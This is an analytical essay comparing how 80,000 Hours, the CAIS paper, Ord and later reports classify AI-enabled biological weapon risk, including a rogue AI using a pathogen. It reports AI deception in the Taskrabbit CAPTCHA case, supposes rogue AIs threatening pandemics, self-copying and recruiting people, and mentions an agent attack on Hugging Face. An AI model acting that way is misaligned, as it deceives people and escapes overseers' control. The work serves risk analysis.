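80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* treats bioweapons as the greatest concern among the technologies AI might help people create. The profile also covers cyberweapons and inventions nobody has thought of yet. 80,000 Hours thinks cyberweapons could threaten humanity's existence mainly by opening the way to other weapons. For the unforeseen inventions, it uses Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 risk from unforeseen human causes.

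The misuse profile and the CAIS paper differ on who is likely to do the harm. The CAIS paper begins with a cult. 80,000 Hours thinks rogue states and terrorists are less likely to have AI capable of creating new weapons of mass destruction, because large companies and governments such as those of the United States and China will probably control it. It therefore worries about arms races and great power war as well as terrorism. It acknowledges that terrorists could steal a model, get around its safeguards or use an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download. These routes matter more now that the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, which gives governments and companies little time to prepare before others have similar tools.

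The misuse profile also says that AI systems cannot do science entirely on their own. That claim was reasonable in mid-2025, but AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and now does a growing share of the leading AI companies' research. Laboratory biology is harder to automate because a person or a machine has to handle the materials.

80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* presents AI as making an existing danger worse. Chatbots may lower barriers for less skilled people, while specialised biological models mostly help those who are already skilled. 80,000 Hours warns that the models that beat most expert virologists in tests are now several generations old. It recommends training AI systems not to produce dangerous genetic sequences and limiting access to the most powerful biological models, much the same advice as in the misuse profile.

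This duplication does less harm than it would in Ord's table, where counting a catastrophe twice would distort the total. Someone who wants to screen DNA orders can find the job through either profile. The ranking is more of a problem, because a student who reads only the menu would conclude that engineered pandemics are an established priority and AI misuse a speculative one, although bioweapons are what 80,000 Hours fears most from AI misuse. One plausible reason for the ranking is that the pandemics profile already covers the best-understood part of the problem.

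In its pandemics profile, 80,000 Hours guesses that catastrophic pandemics are "somewhat less pressing" than threats from advanced AI, but probably not massively so. It thinks that AI is more likely to cause an existential catastrophe and that work on AI is more neglected. In favour of biosecurity, it says that experts agree more about what to do, that several measures would very probably work, and that pandemics have already killed people on a huge scale.

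Both profiles use the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which subject experts and people with strong forecasting records estimated the risks of various catastrophes. The AI experts gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, three times the highest figure for extinction through biology, which was 1 percent. Ord's table has the same ratio. The forecasters put extinction by AI at 0.38 percent. Their estimates for biology were generally lower than the experts', and the lowest figure was 1 in 50,000, so their ratio may be as high as 190. Neither comparison settles whether a pandemic started with the help of AI should count under AI or biology, and 80,000 Hours doesn't say.

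### What AI researchers feared in 2023

The misuse profile cites a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues as evidence of expert concern. They surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues and asked 1,345 of them, chosen at random, about eleven worrying scenarios. Respondents rated their concern about each scenario as none, a little, substantial or extreme.

Seventy-three percent of respondents had substantial or extreme concern that AI would let "dangerous groups make powerful tools (e.g. engineered viruses)". A separate item described a powerful AI with wrongly set goals that causes a catastrophe, for example by developing and using powerful weapons. 80,000 Hours doesn't give the exact figure for this item, but it must be lower, between 30 and 71 percent. Every scenario worried more than 30 percent of respondents, and this one was not among the top five, the lowest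 of which scored 71 percent.

The result doesn't show that researchers thought misuse was the more likely route to catastrophe. Respondents could be very concerned about something because it was probable, because it would be terrible, or both, and Grace and colleagues could not separate these reasons. The top concern, at 86 percent, was false information such as deepfakes, which hardly anyone expects to end civilisation. The answers also date from the year after ChatGPT's release, before AI agents could do long pieces of work by themselves, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

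### A shared cause

In February 2026, 80,000 Hours published *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026), an article about what connects these separate problems. It starts from the possibility that AI replaces human workers in the most valuable fields, including science. This could transform society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did, and much faster, because AI systems would help build better ones. Some researchers think a century's worth of progress could happen in a decade.

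Such a rapid change would make several dangers worse at once. AI systems could more easily gather the resources to overpower people if they already held important roles in the economy. Terrorists and states could get new weapons faster than anyone could build defences. Qureshi concedes that the whole forecast may be wrong, for instance if computing power runs short or some tasks are hard to automate.

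Neither risk depends on the forecast, however. Qureshi points out that an AI good only at biotechnology could help people make dangerous pathogens even if it could not trade stocks or run a business. The kind of takeover Fenwick and Qureshi describe would require much broader abilities. The bioweapons problem could therefore become severe first. That is a better reason to give it separate staff and funding than any difference in ultimate cause.

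Qureshi wrote that AI still couldn't reliably do most work that takes people days or longer. Ten months later, that is only partly true, since agents now often complete day-long software tasks.

### Who counts as the biological threat

In March 2026 the 80,000 Hours podcast released an interview with Richard Moulange, a specialist in AI and biosecurity then at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy organisation. Moulange and colleagues had divided potential attackers into five types: novices, highly capable individuals, and groups with some, moderate or high capability. Their example of a capable individual was Bruce Ivins, the American anthrax expert who allegedly sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

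Moulange thinks AI most helps attackers with a middling level of expertise. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pictures this as an S-shaped curve. Let *p*(*x*), the height of the curve, be the chance that an attacker with expertise *x* succeeds. If AI adds a small amount of expertise *d*, that chance rises by about *p*′(*x*) × *d*, where *p*′(*x*) is the steepness of the curve at *x*. The curve is nearly flat at the bottom, where people fail even with help, and at the top, where they would succeed anyway. A harder project shifts the whole curve towards greater expertise, so for the hardest projects only a state programme has enough expertise to benefit.

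The evidence is consistent with this picture, although the samples are small. Most studies of novices have found little benefit from AI. Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave biologists with doctoral-level training little benefit in early 2025, but by the end of that year Claude Opus 4.5 helped them almost enough to cross a danger threshold the company had set in advance. The novice results are hard to reconcile with 80,000 Hours' own career guide. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* says evaluations show that the latest models would already help a nonspecialist who wanted to build a bioweapon. If Moulange is right, AI may add fewer new attackers than Righetti's model assumes, while making people who are nearly capable more likely to succeed.

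Moulange is also deeply worried about states. The US State Department assesses that Russia, Iran and North Korea have pursued biological weapons in recent years, and North Korea in particular could still improve its capabilities. Moulange put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1 to 2 percent. This is close to Righetti's central estimate of 1.05 percent a year, though Righetti counted only lone attackers and very small groups.

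All five types of attacker are human, but later in the interview Moulange also speaks of deterring a threat actor "whether human or AI". Wiblin says that some people who worry about misaligned AI see little point in biosecurity, because they expect a superintelligent system to get around any defence. Moulange replies that even such a system would need DNA, a laboratory, and people or machines to do the work. It might have to order the DNA as a terrorist group would, in which case screening could stop it, or it might have resources more like a state's.

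How much these defences help depends on how fast AI improves. Wiblin suggests that if progress is gradual, a rogue system will be only somewhat ahead of human knowledge, and each additional defence will make an attack less attractive to it. He accepts that the same defences might be useless after a sudden leap to superintelligence.

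## An AI that uses a biological weapon for its own ends

A rogue AI might itself make a biological weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues raise the possibility in one sentence at the start of their chapter on rogue AIs. The AI could design a deadly and contagious weapon, show that it works, and threaten "mutually assured destruction" if people move against it. They add that it could steal cryptocurrency, copy itself to poorly monitored data centres, and hire people as labourers and armed guards.

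80,000 Hours covers this just as briefly. In its profile on power-seeking AI, it writes that AI systems with strong research abilities "might develop bioweapons", seize automated weapons or break into computer networks around the world, and that they could recruit human allies by persuasion or deception. The profile opens with a real case from early 2023, when an AI system could not solve a CAPTCHA, the visual puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The system hired a worker through Taskrabbit to solve it. When the worker asked whether he was working for a robot, the system replied that it had a vision impairment.

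In *The Precipice*, Ord argues that an AI would not need robots to take over if it could pay, persuade or blackmail people into acting for it. In one of the final steps he imagines, the people under its control use weapons of mass destruction to cripple the rest of humanity. These would include biological weapons, though he doesn't single them out.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a threat, which might never become an attack. Their comparison with mutually assured destruction is loose, since no disease can infect software. But AI systems depend on people who run power stations and make computer chips, so a pandemic that killed most of those people could stop the AI from running too. An AI in that position would have more reason to threaten a pandemic than to start one. Robots that could do the same work would remove this restraint, and 80,000 Hours thinks AI labour might make it possible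 to mass-produce them surprisingly soon. Even without a pandemic, a successful threat might permanently end human control.

### One pandemic with four histories

In each of four hypothetical scenarios, an engineered virus kills the same number of people. None of the three sources analyzes these scenarios, so the classifications below apply the sources' definitions.

| What happened | CAIS | Ord | 80,000 Hours |
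|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist builds the virus with a chatbot's help | Malicious use | Engineered pandemics | Catastrophic AI misuse and engineered pandemics |
| A person releases an AI agent with orders to do harm, and it chooses a virus | Unclear: malicious use in 2023, loss of control in 2025 | Unclear: engineered pandemics or unaligned AI | Engineered pandemics; unclear whether also misuse or loss of control |
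| An AI with a goal nobody intended uses the virus to get people out of its way | Rogue AIs | Unclear: unaligned AI, engineered pandemics or both | Loss of control and engineered pandemics |
| A rogue AI hires people who don't know what they are making | Rogue AIs | Unclear: unaligned AI, engineered pandemics or both | Loss of control and engineered pandemics |

Only the terrorist fits clearly into all three schemes. An AI agent ordered to do harm is hard to place in Ord's table because its goals match those of the person who released it but almost no one else's.

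An AI with an unintended goal is hard to classify for a different reason. A virus kills people directly, but an AI has to use something else, such as a virus, a missile or people it has persuaded. If Ord assigned every death to its direct cause, few would count under unaligned AI. He presumably means his estimate for unaligned AI to include takeovers by any method, and his remark about weapons of mass destruction supports this reading. But he gives no rule for assigning deaths, so the same deaths could still be counted twice.

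The hired helpers do much of a terrorist's work without wanting the result, so a scheme based on harmful human intention still classifies the case as rogue AI. The case would be harder to classify if the helpers knew what they were doing. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a rogue AI that makes alliances and offers advanced weapons to countries that could not otherwise get them. If such an AI gave a virus to a cult that wanted to end the world, both the AI and the cult would intend the deaths, for different reasons. The four CAIS categories offer no way to decide whose intention determines the classification.

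### Reasons for and against the division

The main argument for separate categories is that different causes need different remedies. Refusing to serve a cult, for instance, does not fix a company's own faulty system. Hendrycks and colleagues say that technical work makes up a greater share of controlling AI than of addressing their other three risks, which social measures can also reduce. For example, researchers need ways to tell whether a model's statements match its internal state. Such methods matter much more when the model may be hiding a plan than when it is only answering a terrorist's questions.

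They also call power-seeking AI "uniquely adversarial" because, unlike an oil spill, it could resist the people trying to contain it. This distinguishes rogue AI from an accident but not from terrorism, since terrorists also hide, look for weak points and change their plans when somebody blocks them.

Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that their categories interact, and give examples in a short section near the end of the paper. In one, competition leads a company to spend too little on information security, and a malicious person gets hold of a leaked model. In another, competition and poor safety practices lead researchers to mistake more capable AI for safer AI, and they release a powerful system that nobody can control. In a third, an arms race produces more powerful autonomous weapons, which would make a loss of control deadlier.

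None of these examples combines a rogue AI with a biological weapon. The arms race example comes closest, but it involves weapons that armies have built and deployed. The same section discusses how AI could make bioweapons deadlier and easier to obtain, but only as a way of making existing bioterrorism worse.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that they give just a few examples, and any overview has to leave things out. Still, the way they divide the subject makes it easy to omit the questions of what a rogue AI would need in order to make a biological weapon and who could stop it. They discuss biology mainly in the chapter about malicious people, while the chapter on rogue AIs is mostly about goals, power and deception, so neither is an obvious place for those questions.

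### Which safeguards would help

The chapters on malicious use and rogue AIs each end with suggestions. Several apply to biological weapons, and some would work against both malicious users and rogue AIs.

| Suggestion | CAIS chapter | Would it hinder a terrorist? | Would it hinder a rogue AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks and restricted access | Malicious use; customer checks also under rogue AIs | Yes | Only when it needs another company's services |
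| Early detection of pathogens and better protective equipment | Malicious use | Yes | Yes |
| Removing biological capabilities from models | Both | Yes | Yes, unless it can use other tools |
| Training models never to make threats | Rogue AIs | Hardly | Yes, if the training works |
| An international off-switch for AI systems | Rogue AIs | Hardly | Yes, if people dare to use it |

Customer checks assume that the dangerous party is a human customer. A rogue AI doesn't need an account to use its own abilities, but it would have to pass as a customer to rent computers or buy materials. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that AI models could not reliably pass the identity checks for renting cloud computing. Their evidence dates from before December 2025, so newer models may do better. Hendrycks and colleagues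 also mention customer checks in their chapter on rogue AIs, because an off-switch would require governments to know more about who is running AI systems.

Removing a model's biological capabilities is the clearest overlap between the two risks, because it would deprive both the terrorist and the AI of the same knowledge. In the chapter on malicious use, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest leaving biological data out of a general-purpose model's training, or removing its biological capabilities afterwards. In the chapter on rogue AIs, they call for research on finding and removing hidden abilities, such as deception and biological engineering.

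This might not be enough if the AI could use specialised biological software instead. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey that found safeguards in only 3 percent of 375 such tools. They also report that AI agents can now operate biological tools and laboratory equipment.

Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to be able to deactivate AI systems worldwide if a rogue AI emerges. This plan has a weakness that appears only in the crossover case. If the AI had already given human allies a biological weapon, it could threaten a release, and governments might hesitate to deactivate it. Training models never to make threats would address this directly, although Hendrycks and colleagues suggest it as a protection against manipulation. It would be a weak protection on its own, since a rogue AI may well be a system whose training has already failed.

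The yearly risk from humans is *N* × *i* × *s*, where *N* is the number of people able to make a pathogen, *i* is the share who try, and *s* is the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic. Rogue AI adds roughly *r* × *u* × *t*, where *r* is the chance that such a system is at large in a given year, *u* is the chance that it then releases a pathogen, and *t* is the chance that an epidemic follows. Customer checks mainly reduce *N*, and research on controlling AI reduces *r*. Better pandemic defences, such as pathogen detection and protective equipment, reduce the risk from both humans and AI by lowering *s* and *t*.

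Suppose human attackers create a risk of 1 percent a year, close to Righetti's central estimate, and rogue AI adds 0.2 percentage points, a figure chosen only for illustration. Defences that halve *s* and *t* then prevent 0.6 percentage points of risk. Someone who counted only human attackers would put the benefit at 0.5 points and miss a sixth of it. The difference would be smaller if a very capable AI could get around the defences.

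### Where newer classifications put the case

Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which result from the widespread use of AI across society. They put biological weapons under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. Their discussion of malfunctions also covers a person instructing an AI to undermine human control, even though the AI would be doing what that person wanted.

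An AI that uses a biological weapon for its own ends would fit under loss of control, but their discussion of that risk doesn't include this case. They list seven capabilities that could contribute to loss of control, including deception, persuasion and self-replication, and none involves biology. They say an AI might need offensive capabilities to deter people from regaining control, which is the purpose of the bioweapon in the CAIS paper, but for these capabilities they refer readers only to the section on cyberattacks.

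*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four systemic risks: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The code defines loss of control as risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which is broad enough to include a rogue AI with any kind of weapon. A company that follows the code could therefore consider a rogue AI with a biological weapon under loss of control, under CBRN risk, or under both. The list has no separate entry for the combination, so if a company has one team for each risk, the loss-of-control and CBRN teams could each leave it to the other.

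Chin describes six catastrophic risks along seven dimensions, including whether the harm is intended and whether it comes from humans or AI. Chin classes CBRN risk as intentional and coming from humans, and sudden loss of control as coming from an AI, with or without intent. This looks like the CAIS division, but in Chin's worked example of sudden loss of control, taken from a work of fiction, a superintelligent AI creates bioweapons, builds drones and drives humanity extinct.

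Chin allows that cyberattacks can come from either humans or AI, because an AI could in theory carry out an attack alone if it takes place entirely on computers. A biological attack requires physical work. But if an AI hires people to do that work and they don't know what they are making, the plan is still the AI's.

The remedies also depend on how the risk is categorised. For biological attacks by humans, Chin recommends limiting the capabilities of design tools and reducing the severity of a pandemic. For sudden loss of control, the measures mainly apply before the danger arises, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of ability. Pandemic defences get little attention there, even though the AI in the example uses a bioweapon.

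*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, avoids the problem by starting from what an AI can do. Its entry on dangerous capabilities covers mass harm from malicious people, misaligned AI and AI failures. All four histories of the pandemic would fit there, but the entry is so broad that it is little help in choosing a remedy.

A report from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, has the clearest place for an AI that uses a biological weapon for its own ends. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control. Twelve were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage, and they classed two of these by outcome as engineered pandemics. A scenario can be both, because loss of control describes how the disaster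 comes about and engineered pandemic describes the result.

Stix and colleagues also distinguish three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" covers minor incidents, which cause less than about $1.4 billion in damage. "Bounded" loss of control is much worse, but people can eventually contain it. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and includes human extinction. The two pandemic scenarios are bounded, since the four strict scenarios all end in extinction. More than two scenarios may involve biology, because one in which an AI kills everyone with a virus would be counted under extinction.

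Stix and colleagues rank scenarios by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the AI from doing more harm and to interrupt the harm it has already started. In a biological attack, stopping the AI and interrupting the harm are separate problems. The virus could keep spreading after people shut down the AI, so they would need ways to control both. The ranking doesn't capture this difficulty well, because it uses the same estimate of economic damage for severity and persistence.

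In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Greenblatt (2026). The attack was a harmful act that no human had directed, though it involved no biology. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examine how it came about in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the AI evaluator METR.
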